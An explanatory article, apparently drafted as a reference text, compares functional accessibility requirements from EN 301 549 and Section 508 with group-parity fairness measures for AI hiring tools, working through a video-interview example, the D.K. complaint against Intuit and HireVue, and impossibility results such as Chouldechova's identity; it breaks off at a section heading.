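# Specifying AI requirements by functional capability or by protected group

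## Two ways to write the same requirement

People who buy, build or regulate AI systems commonly write two kinds of requirements to keep a system from shutting anyone out. A functional requirement states what the system must do for a person who lacks some ability, such as hearing, or who cannot supply an input the system expects, such as speech. A group-parity requirement states that a statistic of the system's results must be equal, or nearly equal, across listed groups, such as women and men. Functional requirements come from accessibility rules for computers and telephones, and group-parity requirements come from US rules on hiring tests, but both now apply to AI products.

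Take an employer who screens applicants with interview software. The software plays a recorded question on video, and the applicant answers aloud to the camera. A speech recogniser turns the answer into text, a scoring model rates the text, and applicants above a cut-off go on to meet a human interviewer. The employer could write either of these sentences into the purchase contract:

- "An applicant who cannot hear or speak can complete every step."
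- "The pass rate of each listed group is at least 80% of the highest."

The sentence about hearing and speech is a functional requirement. To meet it, the supplier has to change the product by adding captions to every question and a way to answer without speaking. The sentence about pass rates is a group-parity requirement. If half the applicants in the most successful group pass, at least 40% of every other listed group must pass, and the supplier may choose how to achieve this.

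A tool can meet either condition and fail the other. If the supplier adds captions and a box for typed answers, a deaf applicant can finish, but the speech recogniser may still mistranscribe the dialect of one ethnic group. Members of that group, who answer aloud, would then score badly and pass at half the rate of everyone else. Pass rates could also match across sexes and races even though nobody has added captions. Deaf applicants are few and belong to both sexes and every race, so their failures barely change the pass rates the employer is watching.

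### A real interview

A dispute in Colorado resembles the example. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed claims with state and federal agencies against Intuit, a financial software company, and HireVue, which supplies video-interview software. The *Complaint of Discrimination* identifies the applicant only as D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked tax seasons at Intuit since 2019 and applied in 2024 for promotion to seasonal manager. She alleges that she asked for human captioning during the video interview and did not get it, that parts of the spoken content had no subtitles, and that the feedback after her rejection included advice to "practice active listening".

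Her claim covers both disability and race, as in the example. It alleges that speech recognisers make far more errors on deaf speech, and that they also do worse on the speech of non-white speakers, including speakers of Indigenous dialects of English. These are allegations, not findings. The *Complaint of Discrimination* describes how HireVue's platform can transcribe and score answers, but does not show that a model scored this particular interview.

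The case shows a weakness in the wording of the functional sentence above. D.K. answered the questions, so a literal-minded tester could report that she completed every step. The requirement works only if "complete" includes knowing what the question was and having one's answer received accurately. An earlier episode at Intuit shows the same problem, if her account is right. Software that measured how closely she followed a customer-service script marked her as departing from it because it misheard words she had said. Intuit moved her from telephone calls to text chat and did not change the software.

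### Requirements, tests and audits

In standards and contracts, a requirement is a statement that a product must satisfy, and a test is a procedure for finding out whether it does. To test the functional sentence, a tester can mute the sound, unplug the microphone and try to get from the invitation email to a submitted interview. Asking deaf applicants to try is better still. To test the parity sentence, an analyst counts how many people in each group took the interview and how many passed, then compares the pass rates. An audit is a wider examination of whether a system meets its requirements, usually by someone who did not build it. The auditor may run tests or only inspect the records of tests that others ran. A product conforms to a standard when tests show that it meets every applicable requirement.

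Muting the sound tests the product alone, so a tester can do it on a single copy before anyone has applied for a job. A pass rate also depends on who applies, so the same software can meet the 80% condition with one employer's applicants and fail it with another's. A supplier can run a trial on a sample of people in advance, but the trial predicts later results only as well as the sample resembles the actual applicants.

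The two forms also group people differently. An ability category, such as "users who cannot hear", is defined by what users can or cannot do in a given task. A protected group, such as women or the members of one race, shares a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The terms overlap, since disability is itself a protected characteristic in many countries. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) follows a United Nations convention in defining disability as a mismatch between the available infrastructure and a person's needs. Under that definition, a spoken question disables a deaf applicant but the same question in print does not. Membership of an ability category therefore depends on the task, while membership of a protected group mostly stays the same from one task to the next.

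### What the comparison turns on

How useful either form is in practice depends partly on whether people can specify the requirement and measure the result with reasonable effort. The parity sentence fits on one line and takes only division to check, but it requires a group label for every applicant. Trewin pointed out that disability labels are often missing because many people prefer not to disclose and US law bars prospective employers from asking. The functional sentence needs no labels, but someone has to spell out what counts as success at each step for each missing ability, and that has proved hard. TEITAC (2008), a US advisory committee of 41 organisations that reviewed the federal accessibility rules for technology, listed the lack of testability and of testing methods among the problems its members discussed but could not agree how to resolve.

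The two requirements also differ in whether an outsider can check them. Anyone invited to the interview can find out whether the questions have captions, but pass rates by group are in the employer's files. D.K. reports the missing subtitles from her own interview. On the scoring, the *Complaint of Discrimination* argues from what is likely, citing published research on popular speech recognisers, including a study in which they got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. That is decent evidence about speech recognition in general, but much weaker evidence about how HireVue's product treats deaf applicants as a group.

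A worked example from Trewin shows whom a requirement written by protected group can miss. A job attracts 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, and an AI system uses an online test, résumés and letters to pick 20 for interview. Parity between disabled and other applicants requires one of the 20 to be disabled, so that both groups have a selection rate of 2%. Suppose that five of the 50 use assistive technology, meaning equipment or software such as a screen reader that maintains or extends what a person can do, and that the test works badly with it. They answer slowly, and the system treats slowness as lack of skill. All five can be rejected while the shortlist still includes one disabled applicant and so meets parity exactly.

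A functional requirement about screen readers would catch that failure. It would miss another that Trewin described, in which recruiters overlook disabled applicants for years, a developer trains a model on their decisions, and the model repeats the pattern. An applicant can use such a system easily and still have no chance of being selected. Only the selection results would reveal this problem, and even they would be almost useless when just one of the 20 places is expected to go to a disabled applicant, because selecting one more or one fewer would move the group's selection rate from 2% to 4% or 0%.

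### Three meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" is ambiguous in this area because three groups of writers use it differently. In accessibility work, it refers to a user's abilities, such as seeing, hearing, speaking or gripping. The Access Board's *Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Standards and Guidelines* (2017), the current US federal rule, uses the word in this sense when it describes assistive technology as hardware or software that increases or maintains the "functional capabilities" of people with disabilities.

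AI researchers mostly use the word "capability" for how well a model does a task, such as transcribing speech, writing code or proving theorems. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use it for what a person is really able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of a community. Sen argued that equal resources do not bring equal capability, because a person who needs a wheelchair has to spend part of the same income on getting around.

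All three senses of capability apply to the video interview. User ability includes whether the applicant can hear the question. Model skill includes how accurately the recogniser handles a deaf accent, and a more skilled recogniser lets more people get through the interview with the voices they have. Capability as Sen and Nussbaum understand it includes whether the applicant has a real chance at the job. Both contract sentences are arguably meant to provide that chance, but it also depends on schooling, transport, the labour market and much else that no software supplier controls. Requirements by "functional capability" concern the user's ability, and the comparison with group parity uses only that sense.

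### Where the two forms come from

The functional form grew out of government purchasing. In 1986, as federal offices came to depend on electronic equipment, the US Congress added Section 508 to the Rehabilitation Act so that employees with disabilities could use that equipment, according to TEITAC. Congress strengthened the section in 1998 and told the Access Board, the federal agency that writes accessibility standards, to publish technical and functional performance criteria. The revised provisions took effect in June 2001. The functional performance criteria state functional requirements in short phrases such as "without vision". The early US standards grouped their technical provisions by type of product, which worked poorly once a telephone could also read email and open web pages. In 2008 TEITAC recommended grouping them by feature instead, and warned that fixed checklists would tend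 to stifle innovation and delay new technology for disabled people. In Europe, the European Commission asked three standards bodies in 2005 for accessibility requirements that public buyers could use, and in 2014 they published EN 301 549, the first European standard of its kind. A 2016 EU directive on public-sector websites and apps relied on it, and the Access Board aligned its own revision of January 2017 with the European text so that a product could meet both.

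The parity form began in court. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that hiring practices which disproportionately exclude minority candidates can be illegal whatever the employer intended, a doctrine lawyers call disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, the source of the 80% in the example. The rule covers "any race, sex, or ethnic group" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a list that does not include disability. It is also milder than the contract sentence modelled on it,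 because a shortfall counts as evidence of adverse impact and the employer can still defend the test by showing that it is related to the job.

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the Justice Department, concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, since unequal outcomes could make them liable regardless of their likely intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has also moved to rescind them, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

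In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows defends the doctrine as one of the few existing tools for holding anyone accountable when automated hiring goes wrong. She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. OPM has kept the rule that federal hiring tests be job-related. The dispute is over what an unequal pass rate can trigger by itself. For employers outside the federal government, the DOJ opinion changes less than the headlines suggest, because it neither amends the statute nor ends private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. The opinion also leaves the accessibility rules unchanged, since it concerns Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers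 race and sex in employment.

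## How accessibility standards state functional requirements

An employer writing a contract knows which interview software is on offer, but a public standard has to state the same kind of requirement for unknown products, including some that nobody has built yet. EN 301 549, the European standard, and the US rules under Section 508 each contain a short list of functional performance criteria and a much longer list of technical clauses on features such as keyboards, subtitles and volume.

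On 2 September 2026 ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, published version 4.1.1 of the European standard, which it wrote with two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* (Antonucci Rezende, 2026) called the new version an important step for disabled people. It will take legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) expects on 16 December. Until then version 3.2.1, from 2021, stays in force. After citation, authorities will presume that a product meeting version 4.1.1 also meets the EU's two main accessibility laws, the directive on public-sector websites and apps and the European Accessibility Act, which since June 2025 has covered a range of products and services from any company trading in the EU.

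The main technical change is that the clauses on web pages, documents and software now follow version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of testable rules from the World Wide Web Consortium, instead of version 2.1. Section 508 still uses version 2.0. The criteria appear in the November 2025 draft, ETSI's *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2025). "ICT" stands for information and communication technology, the standards' term for everything they cover. ETSI's drafting log, *Latest EN 301 549 editorial draft*, lists a later version with further edits, so the published wording may differ in places.

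### The logical form

Under the draft's first criterion, a product with a visual mode of operation "shall provide at least one mode of operation that does not require vision". Section 508 has nearly the same sentence. A mode of operation is a way to perceive and control a system, such as by sight and touch or by speech and hearing.

Write *a* for an ability, *f* for a function of the product (paying, say, or submitting an answer) and *m* for a mode. The requirement is then:

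∀*f* ∃*m* [ *m* performs *f*, and *m* does not need *a* ]

In words, for every function there is a mode that performs it without using ability *a*.

The words "for every function" come from outside the criterion. Under the criterion alone, a supplier could argue that a ticket machine passes if it reads out only its welcome screen. The draft rules out this argument with a note about access to the "full functionality" of the product, and the U.S. Access Board's *Revised 508 Standards and 255 Guidelines* do so with a separate provision, E203, which covers "all functionality".

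The opening condition, that the product has a visual mode, barely changes what the criterion requires, because a product without one already works without vision. The condition mainly helps a tester see whether the criterion is relevant. The draft's voice criterion is odder because it applies where a product "requires vocal input" but calls for a mode that does not require any. No product can meet both the condition and the requirement, so the criterion in effect bans requiring users to speak.

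The order of "every" and "there is" also matters. The formula above allows a different mode for each function, so a machine would pass even if a blind customer could withdraw cash by listening through headphones but needed a braille display to check a balance. Putting "there is" first makes the formula stricter, because one mode must then perform every function without *a*. The draft uses the stricter order in some places, such as clause 5.5, which calls for a mode in which users can control all the manually operated functions by touch, without vision. Where users have to switch modes, clause 5.2 requires that they can turn on an accessibility feature without the ability it substitutes for. A screen reader that users can start only by finding an icon on the screen would not meet this requirement.

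A larger gap is that each criterion removes only one ability at a time, so software can meet two criteria and still exclude someone who lacks both abilities. Suppose the interview software has one mode with captioned questions and spoken answers, and another with audio-only questions and typed answers. The first mode satisfies the hearing criterion and the second satisfies the voice criterion, but a deaf applicant who does not speak can use neither. The contract sentence about "an applicant who cannot hear or speak" is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean someone who lacks either ability or someone who lacks both. For users with several needs, the draft only notes that designers may address them by considering several criteria together. Clause 6.4, on automated telephone services, is stricter. It requires that callers be able to get the information and carry out the tasks "without the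 use of hearing or speech", and a note applies this both to operating the service and to taking in the information it provides.

### How well the mode works

"Performs" and "needs" are yes-or-no terms, so the formula does not account for quality. A typed interview that takes four times as long as the spoken one is still a mode that does not need speech, and captions with every fifth word wrong are arguably still a mode that does not need hearing. Both texts refer to quality in general terms. The draft says its criteria ensure "equivalent functionality", and E203 requires federal agencies to give disabled people access to information "comparable" to other people's. Neither phrase comes with a number or a way of measuring, so a buyer and a supplier could disagree about whether bad captions pass.

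The draft's technical clauses include numerical requirements. A player must show each subtitle within 100 milliseconds of its time code, and video calls must run at 20 frames per second or more, which helps people who sign or lip-read. But the draft's clauses on subtitle playback don't limit the number of wrong words.

The history of the standard suggests why. ETSI (2021), a report first issued in 2014 on how the original drafters worked, describes a proposal to cap errors in real-time text, which appears on the recipient's screen as the sender types. The proposal drew on telecommunications recommendations that quoted an error rate of 0.2%. The drafters left the cap out, partly because it was unclear how to measure that rate. They also "reluctantly" dropped a minimum contrast of 3 to 1 for printed labels on equipment, after they searched and consulted experts but found no standard way to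 measure it.

Leaving out requirements that nobody can measure is fair to suppliers, but it means the gaps in the standard depend on what can be measured rather than on the harm to users. This gap is serious for AI-generated captions and image descriptions, because their accuracy determines whether they are useful at all.

### Eleven European criteria and nine American ones

The draft lists eleven criteria. Section 508 lists nine (302.1 to 302.9) and covers the other two subjects in its technical chapter on hardware.

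| European criterion (draft) | Applies where the product | What the product must provide | Section 508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2.1 Without vision | has a visual mode | A mode that does not need vision | 302.1 |
| 4.2.2 Limited vision | has a visual mode | Features that help users make better use of limited vision | 302.2 |
| 4.2.3 Without perception of colour | has a visual mode | A visual mode that does not need colour perception | 302.3 |
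| 4.2.4 Without hearing | has an auditory mode | A mode that does not need hearing | 302.4 |
| 4.2.5 Limited hearing | has an auditory mode | Enhanced audio features | 302.5 |
| 4.2.6 No or limited vocal capability | requires vocal input | A mode that does not need the user's voice | 302.6 |
| 4.2.7 Limited manipulation or strength | requires manual actions | Alternative actions without manipulation, simultaneous action or hand strength | 302.7; strength is in 302.8 |
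| 4.2.8 Limited reach | is free-standing or installed | Everything needed for operation within reach of all users | 302.8 |
| 4.2.9 Photosensitive seizure triggers | has a visual mode | A default mode that minimises triggers or, for audiovisual material, a warning | Flashing limit in 408.3 |
| 4.2.10 Limited cognition, language or learning | (always applies) | Features or presentation that make it simpler and easier to understand and use | 302.9 |
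| 4.2.11 Privacy | has accessibility features | The same privacy for users of those features as for other users | Privacy clause 405.1 |

The criteria on vision, colour, hearing and voice fit the formula well. The colour criterion also requires the alternative to be a *visual* mode, so a supplier cannot satisfy it by reading the screen aloud to colour-blind users.

The criteria on limited vision and limited hearing are looser, because they concern people who have some sight or hearing and want to use it. The draft's notes suggest magnification, contrast control and reduction of background noise. People need different amounts of magnification, and the criterion sets no level. The criterion on cognition is looser still, because "simpler and easier" has no stated baseline. A supplier could probably point to something in almost any product that makes it easier to use than it would otherwise be.

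Privacy is the only entry about a side effect of accessibility. When a cash machine speaks a customer's balance through a loudspeaker, other people can hear it, so the notes suggest a headphone connection. Privacy is also a concern when a blind person has an AI service describe a bank letter that a sighted person would read alone.

### Why the criteria name no diagnosis

No criterion mentions a medical condition. Even the one on seizures regulates flashing without naming epilepsy. According to the draft, differences in ability "may be permanent, temporary or situational", whereas the original edition mentioned only permanent and temporary limits. For example, a blind person, a patient recovering from eye surgery and a driver watching the road all need a mode that works without vision.

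The drafters of that edition chose wording that fits the social model of disability, according to ETSI's report. On that model, as in the definition Trewin uses, a person's surroundings cause much of their disability. The wording also makes practical sense because a diagnosis gives a designer little information about what to build. One person may need large print, while another with the same eye disease may need speech.

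While the US rule was in draft, an equipment company and a trade association wanted the Access Board to state the minimum abilities that operators of certain products would need. Their example was a blind person running a high-volume copier, who could not monitor the machine visually. The Board refused. It deliberately made no assumptions in its standards about the abilities a job requires. The Board reasoned that the job may well include checking the printed pages by eye, but that this does not exempt the copier's core functions from the standards.

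A mapping specialist asked for an exception for maps and similar visual material because the specialist knew of no other way to convey the information in them. The Board rejected that request as well, reasoning that accessibility improves as technology advances. Models that describe images now offer another way to convey this information, though an imperfect one.

### Broad criteria and testable clauses

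Clause 4 of EN 301 549 contains broad criteria, and clauses 5 to 13 contain narrower requirements that a tester can check on a product. A table in Annex B links the two, and Annex C contains a test for each requirement in clauses 5 to 13.

Text size shows how the layers connect. Criterion 4.2.2 calls for features that help people use limited vision, which nobody can measure directly. Clause 5.1.4 turns part of that into a measurable requirement. Where users cannot enlarge the text with the platform's own tools or with assistive technology, the product must have a mode in which a lower-case "x" is at least 16 CSS pixels high (a unit used in web design). To convert this height to millimetres, the tester multiplies 16 by the viewing distance in millimetres and divides by 2,690. The letter must therefore be about 2.4 mm high on a handheld device viewed from 400 mm, and about 3.6 mm high on a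 kiosk viewed from 600 mm. Two testers with rulers should agree on the result. The criterion also covers a person who needs letters 10 mm high, but the clause does not require letters that large at either distance.

The US rules leave some people out in the same way. WCAG 2.0 requires text to enlarge to 200%, and some commenters told the Access Board that this was too little for people with low vision. The Board accepted that a figure such as 400% might let some of these people manage without assistive technology, but kept 200% to stay consistent with other countries' rules. In Europe, a commenter pointed out that the draft reach dimensions covered wheelchair users but not people on crutches, people with walking frames or short people. ETSI's drafters replied that providing for them would require further research into their body measurements.

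Annex B marks each link as primary or secondary support. The WCAG rule that software must work from a keyboard gives primary support to people without vision and to people with limited manipulation. It gives secondary support to people who cannot speak, since they can sometimes type instead. The rule on flashing supports only the seizure criterion. A buyer can use this table to find the clauses that matter most to a particular kind of user.

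The tests in Annex C follow mechanically from the requirements. Nearly every requirement opens with "Where ICT", followed by a condition. In the test, that condition becomes a precondition and the rest of the sentence becomes a series of checks. If the precondition is false, the product complies by default. For the clause on biometrics, a tester would first check whether the product uses a biological characteristic such as a fingerprint. If it does, the tester would try to log in and operate the product some other way. According to ETSI's report, some tests still depend on human judgement, and testers of large software products have to work from samples because one interface may contain thousands of text fields.

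The drafters also considered grading the requirements as minimum, typical or superior, but dropped the idea. A feature that is essential to one user may be worthless to another, so they saw no way to rank the requirements. A product therefore has to meet every requirement that applies, and a strong result for blind users does not make up for a failure with deaf users, as it could if results were averaged across all users.

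### The objection that nobody can test the criteria

Suppliers objected to the criteria early on. The first US proposal, in 2010, used the criteria as a fallback for products that the technical rules did not fit, but the second, in 2011, would have required every product to meet them. According to ETSI's report, this caused alarm because the criteria were so broad that no supplier could give "incontrovertible evidence" of meeting them, and a customer or competitor could challenge the claim at any time. Buyers also could not tell whether two suppliers had interpreted the same broad sentence in the same way.

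Experts in the US tried to make the criteria more precise, and the European drafters looked closely at doing the same. But making a criterion more precise also narrowed it, until it resembled another technical clause. The European drafters therefore stopped trying to test the criteria. They rewrote them as "functional performance statements", which describe what users need, and left the testing to clauses 5 to 13. Because the statements didn't need a test, the drafters could add ones on cognition and privacy, which the US draft lacked. They argued that cognitive impairments vary too much for any single test of success.

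In this reply, the drafters conceded the objection. A product that passes the technical clauses is "consistent with" the needs in clause 4, but passing is not equivalent to meeting those needs, and a supplier may be able to do much more for users than the tests capture. The drafters still expected buyers to ask first how well a product met the statements in clause 4, and to treat the test results as evidence.

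Practice seems to have been less ambitious. In a 2019 exchange on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, an accessibility consultant asked whether anyone had to test the statements separately, and quoted the standard's compliance annex, which says "Clause 4 is informative and does not contain requirements that require testing". Evan (2019), another practitioner, agreed that suppliers did not need the statements to report conformance. The usual template for suppliers' conformance reports has a section for them, but Evan did not know how often buyers read it. One mailing list exchange is weak evidence about a whole market, but suppliers have little reason to spend money on meeting statements that nobody tests.

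The 2025 draft brings back the name "criteria" and the word "shall". It still lists the "specific testable criteria" separately, in clauses 5 to 13. The practical effect of the stronger wording will depend on how authorities and buyers treat clause 4 once version 4.1.1 takes effect.

### Functions that no clause anticipates

Section 508 gives the functional performance criteria a more definite role. Under provision E204, where the technical chapters on hardware and software "do not address one or more functions" of a product, those functions must conform to the criteria. The US rule therefore applies testable clauses to familiar technology and the broad criteria to the rest.

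The fallback can apply to new AI products even if the Access Board did not foresee them. A federal agency might buy a desk assistant that staff can operate only by speaking. The hardware chapter has clauses on speech output, volume, keys and reach, but no general clause on operating a product without speech. If the software rules do not cover the device either, E204 applies criterion 302.6, and the device fails unless it can also take commands without speech.

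Clause 4 of the draft EN 301 549 has no equivalent to the US rule for unforeseen functions. A product complies when it passes the tests that apply to it, so testers don't check a function that no clause covers. The US rule is stronger on paper for such functions, but an agency and a supplier can disagree in good faith about whether a new function meets a broad criterion, which is the problem suppliers complained about in 2011.

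People can also disagree about what counts as a function. The proposed version of E204 referred to "features". A technology company objected that software has many features and that checking each one would be onerous. The Access Board changed the word to "functions" and explained that it intended buyers to consider a product's functionality "holistically". The rule's list of definitions contains neither word. Whether E204 applies to an assistant that drafts replies inside an email program depends on whether the assistant is a new function or one more feature of a program whose functions the technical clauses already cover.

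The criteria's one other use in the US rule is to judge substitutes. A supplier may depart from a technical clause if an alternative design, judged against the criteria, gives disabled people substantially equivalent or better access. A company that replaced a kiosk's keypad with a conversational interface could try to justify the change this way, but it would have to show that people who cannot speak, cannot hear or cannot see the screen are at least as well off as before.

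Section 508 also contains exemptions. An agency that finds conformance an undue burden can buy a nonconforming product if an official documents the reasons, but it must still give disabled people the information another way. If no conforming product is on the market, the agency buys the one that "best meets" the standards. EN 301 549 has no such provisions because it is a voluntary standard, and ETSI's drafters held that exemptions belong in the laws that refer to it.

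### Clauses that already apply to AI systems

Face and voice recognition are among the most widely used forms of AI, and both texts already restrict them. Under clause 5.3 of the draft, a product may not rely on a biological characteristic, such as a fingerprint, retina, voice or face, as the only means of identifying its user or of controlling the product. The clause has the same form as the criteria, but it refers to a characteristic such as a fingerprint the sensor can read instead of an ability such as hearing.

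Section 508 has nearly the same rule in provision 403, but allows a product to depend entirely on biometrics if it offers at least two kinds that use different characteristics. A door lock that accepts a face or a fingerprint passes, even though someone with facial injuries and no readable fingerprints cannot open it. The draft of EN 301 549 has no such exception. Its wording might still allow a second biometric as the alternative, since neither would then be the only means, but a PIN or a card would meet the rule under either reading.

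Neither clause limits how often the recogniser may fail. A login system that rejects the faces of one ethnic group ten times as often as others satisfies both clauses, as long as it also accepts a PIN. A group-parity requirement on rejection rates would prohibit this. The clauses also cover only identification and control, so as worded they do not apply to an interview tool that rates how confident an applicant sounds.

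Clause 5.1.7 of the draft, "Access without speech", applies only to closed functionality, where users cannot attach or install their own assistive technology, as with most public kiosks. If users need speech to operate that functionality, the product must offer another way to give input. A voice-operated ticket machine clearly falls under the clause. Video-interview software that runs in an ordinary browser probably does not, although according to ETSI's draft, a product can be closed in practice even if nobody designed it that way.

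For open software, the closest protection is the WCAG keyboard rule, but its effect on the interview is uncertain. An applicant may be able to start and stop the recording from the keyboard but still have to answer aloud. Whether the software passes depends on whether the tester counts giving the answer as one of its functions. The voice criteria are clearer because Criterion 302.6 applies wherever a product uses speech "for input, control, or operation", and a spoken answer is input.

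The draft applies more clearly to telephone agents. Clause 6.4 requires voice mail, automated attendants and interactive voice response systems to offer a route that needs neither hearing nor speech. AI agents that answer customer calls fit most naturally into the last of these categories. The draft also requires real-time text wherever a product supports live two-way voice conversation, and a note extends this to calls with "an autonomous ICT at one end". A deaf customer should therefore be able to type to the agent during the call and read its replies. The draft limits the delay in transmitting characters but sets no standard for how well the agent must understand the text.

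## What group-parity requirements demand

The accessibility standards rarely specify how often a product may get things wrong. Group-parity requirements concern such rates but limit only the differences between groups, so what they demand depends heavily on which rate whoever writes the requirement picks. Suppose the interview tool has assessed 400 applicants from each of two protected groups, A and B, and the employer somehow knows which of them would do the job well.

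| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and passed (true positives, TP) | 160 | 80 |
| Suitable but failed (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 20 |
| Unsuitable but passed (false positives, FP) | 40 | 20 |
| Unsuitable and failed (true negatives, TN) | 160 | 280 |
| All | 400 | 400 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are suitable, here 50% in group A and 25% in group B. Such a gap may come from unequal schooling or from where the employer advertised. It may also be an artefact, if "suitable" means "like the people past managers rated highly" and those managers were prejudiced.

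### What each measure compares

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal pass rates:

(TP + FP) ÷ all applicants is the same in every group.

Here 200 of 400 pass in group A and 100 of 400 in group B, so the tool fails. The impact ratio expresses the shortfall as one number:

impact ratio = the group's pass rate ÷ the highest pass rate of any group.

Group B's ratio is 25% ÷ 50% = 0.5, far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. Neither formula includes applicants' suitability, so an employer who hired at random would do very well on both.

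Equal opportunity compares only the suitable applicants:

TP ÷ (TP + FN) is the same in every group.

The tool passes 80% of the suitable applicants in both groups, so it meets this requirement despite the gap in pass rates. Equalised odds is stricter, because unsuitable applicants must also pass equally often:

TP ÷ (TP + FN) and FP ÷ (FP + TN) are each the same in every group.

Unsuitable applicants pass three times as often in group A (40 of 200, or 20%) as in group B (20 of 300, or 6.7%), so the tool fails. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro introduced both conditions in 2016.

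Predictive parity takes the recruiter's point of view. Among the people who pass, the same share should be suitable whichever group they belong to:

TP ÷ (TP + FP) is the same in every group.

That share is 80% in both groups, so the tool meets it. Calibration extends the idea from passing to every score the tool can give. In the definition that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses, people with the same score must be equally likely to have the outcome in question:

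P(suitable | score *s*, group A) = P(suitable | score *s*, group B) for every *s*.

Calibration lets a recruiter read a score of 70 the same way for every group, but it does not guarantee predictive parity at a given cut-off. If most of the group A candidates who pass score in the 90s and most of those in group B only just pass, the successful candidates from group A will turn out well more often, even though each score means the same thing in both groups.

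Of these six measures, only demographic parity and the impact ratio don't assume that somebody knows who is suitable. Employers don't find out how rejected applicants would have performed, so they have to guess at the false negatives. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) used only pass rates to examine the measures in New York City's hiring-tool law because they lacked such data.

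They found a different problem, which is that the impact ratio can depend on the cut-off. Many tools give a score, and somebody has to set a cut-off before there is a pass rate. In one of their theoretical examples, both groups' scores follow a bell curve around 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviations are 5 and 15, a cut-off of 50 passes half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1. A cut-off of 65 passes about 16% of the more spread-out group and about 0.1% of the other.

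The city's measure for scored tools compares how many people in each group score above the median, so it would miss this disparity. Filippi and colleagues also had scores from ten models for 77,460 real candidates of a recruitment company that used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They compared results by sex and by ethnicity for each model. In 4 of these 20 comparisons, the median and the company's cut-off gave different results under the four-fifths rule, and in 3 of those the model passed at the median but failed at the cut-off.

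### Why one tool cannot meet them all

The tool in the table meets equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails the other requirements. Simple algebra shows that to fix this, the supplier would have to predict perfectly or change the base rates.

Write *p* for a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of passes who are suitable, FNR (false-negative rate) for the share of suitable applicants who fail, and FPR (false-positive rate) for the share of unsuitable applicants who pass. In a group of *N* people:

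TP = *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) and FP = *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR.

By the definition of PPV, FP ÷ TP = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Putting the two expressions into that equation and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The identity follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any way of sorting people into passes and fails, including a human interviewer's. Once PPV and FNR are equal across groups, only the base rate can still differ on the right-hand side, so unequal base rates force unequal false-positive rates unless the tool passes only suitable applicants or passes no suitable applicants. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and ⅓ × 0.25 × 0.8 = 6.7% for group B.

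The supplier can instead equalise the false-positive rates by passing the same 20% of unsuitable applicants in group B. The tool then passes 80 suitable and 60 unsuitable applicants from group B. It now meets equalised odds, but only 57% of the group B applicants it passes are suitable, so a recruiter has reason to trust a pass from group B less. Group B's pass rate rises to 35%, giving an impact ratio of 0.7, which still fails the four-fifths rule.

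Equalised odds and demographic parity conflict for a similar reason. When both groups share the same true-positive rate (TPR, which is 1 − FNR) and the same FPR, the gap in their pass rates is:

(*p*_A − *p*_B) × (TPR − FPR).

With unequal base rates, this is zero only if suitable and unsuitable applicants pass equally often, as they would in a lottery.

Chouldechova worked out the identity because of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the score met predictive parity, and both claims were correct. In the disputed Florida data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal predictive values and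 equal false-negative rates, that difference alone would make the Black false-positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that stand for probabilities. They set three conditions:

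- Among people in a group with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold at once only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the software with a panel of people would not avoid it.

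Smola and Smola (2026) extend these results in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of three conditions: equal distributions of scores, equalised odds at every cut-off, and equal meaning of each score. They also prove that no finite list of parity criteria can certify a tool as fair, because if the two groups' data differ in any way, the tool violates some criterion outside the list.

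The theorem is probably less of a problem for requirement writers than it sounds, because it counts every statistical difference between the groups, including those nobody would object to. In the paper's own test on COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the two best-chosen criteria was too small to measure. But those criteria were mathematical constructions that would be hard to write into a contract.

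### How far a tolerance helps

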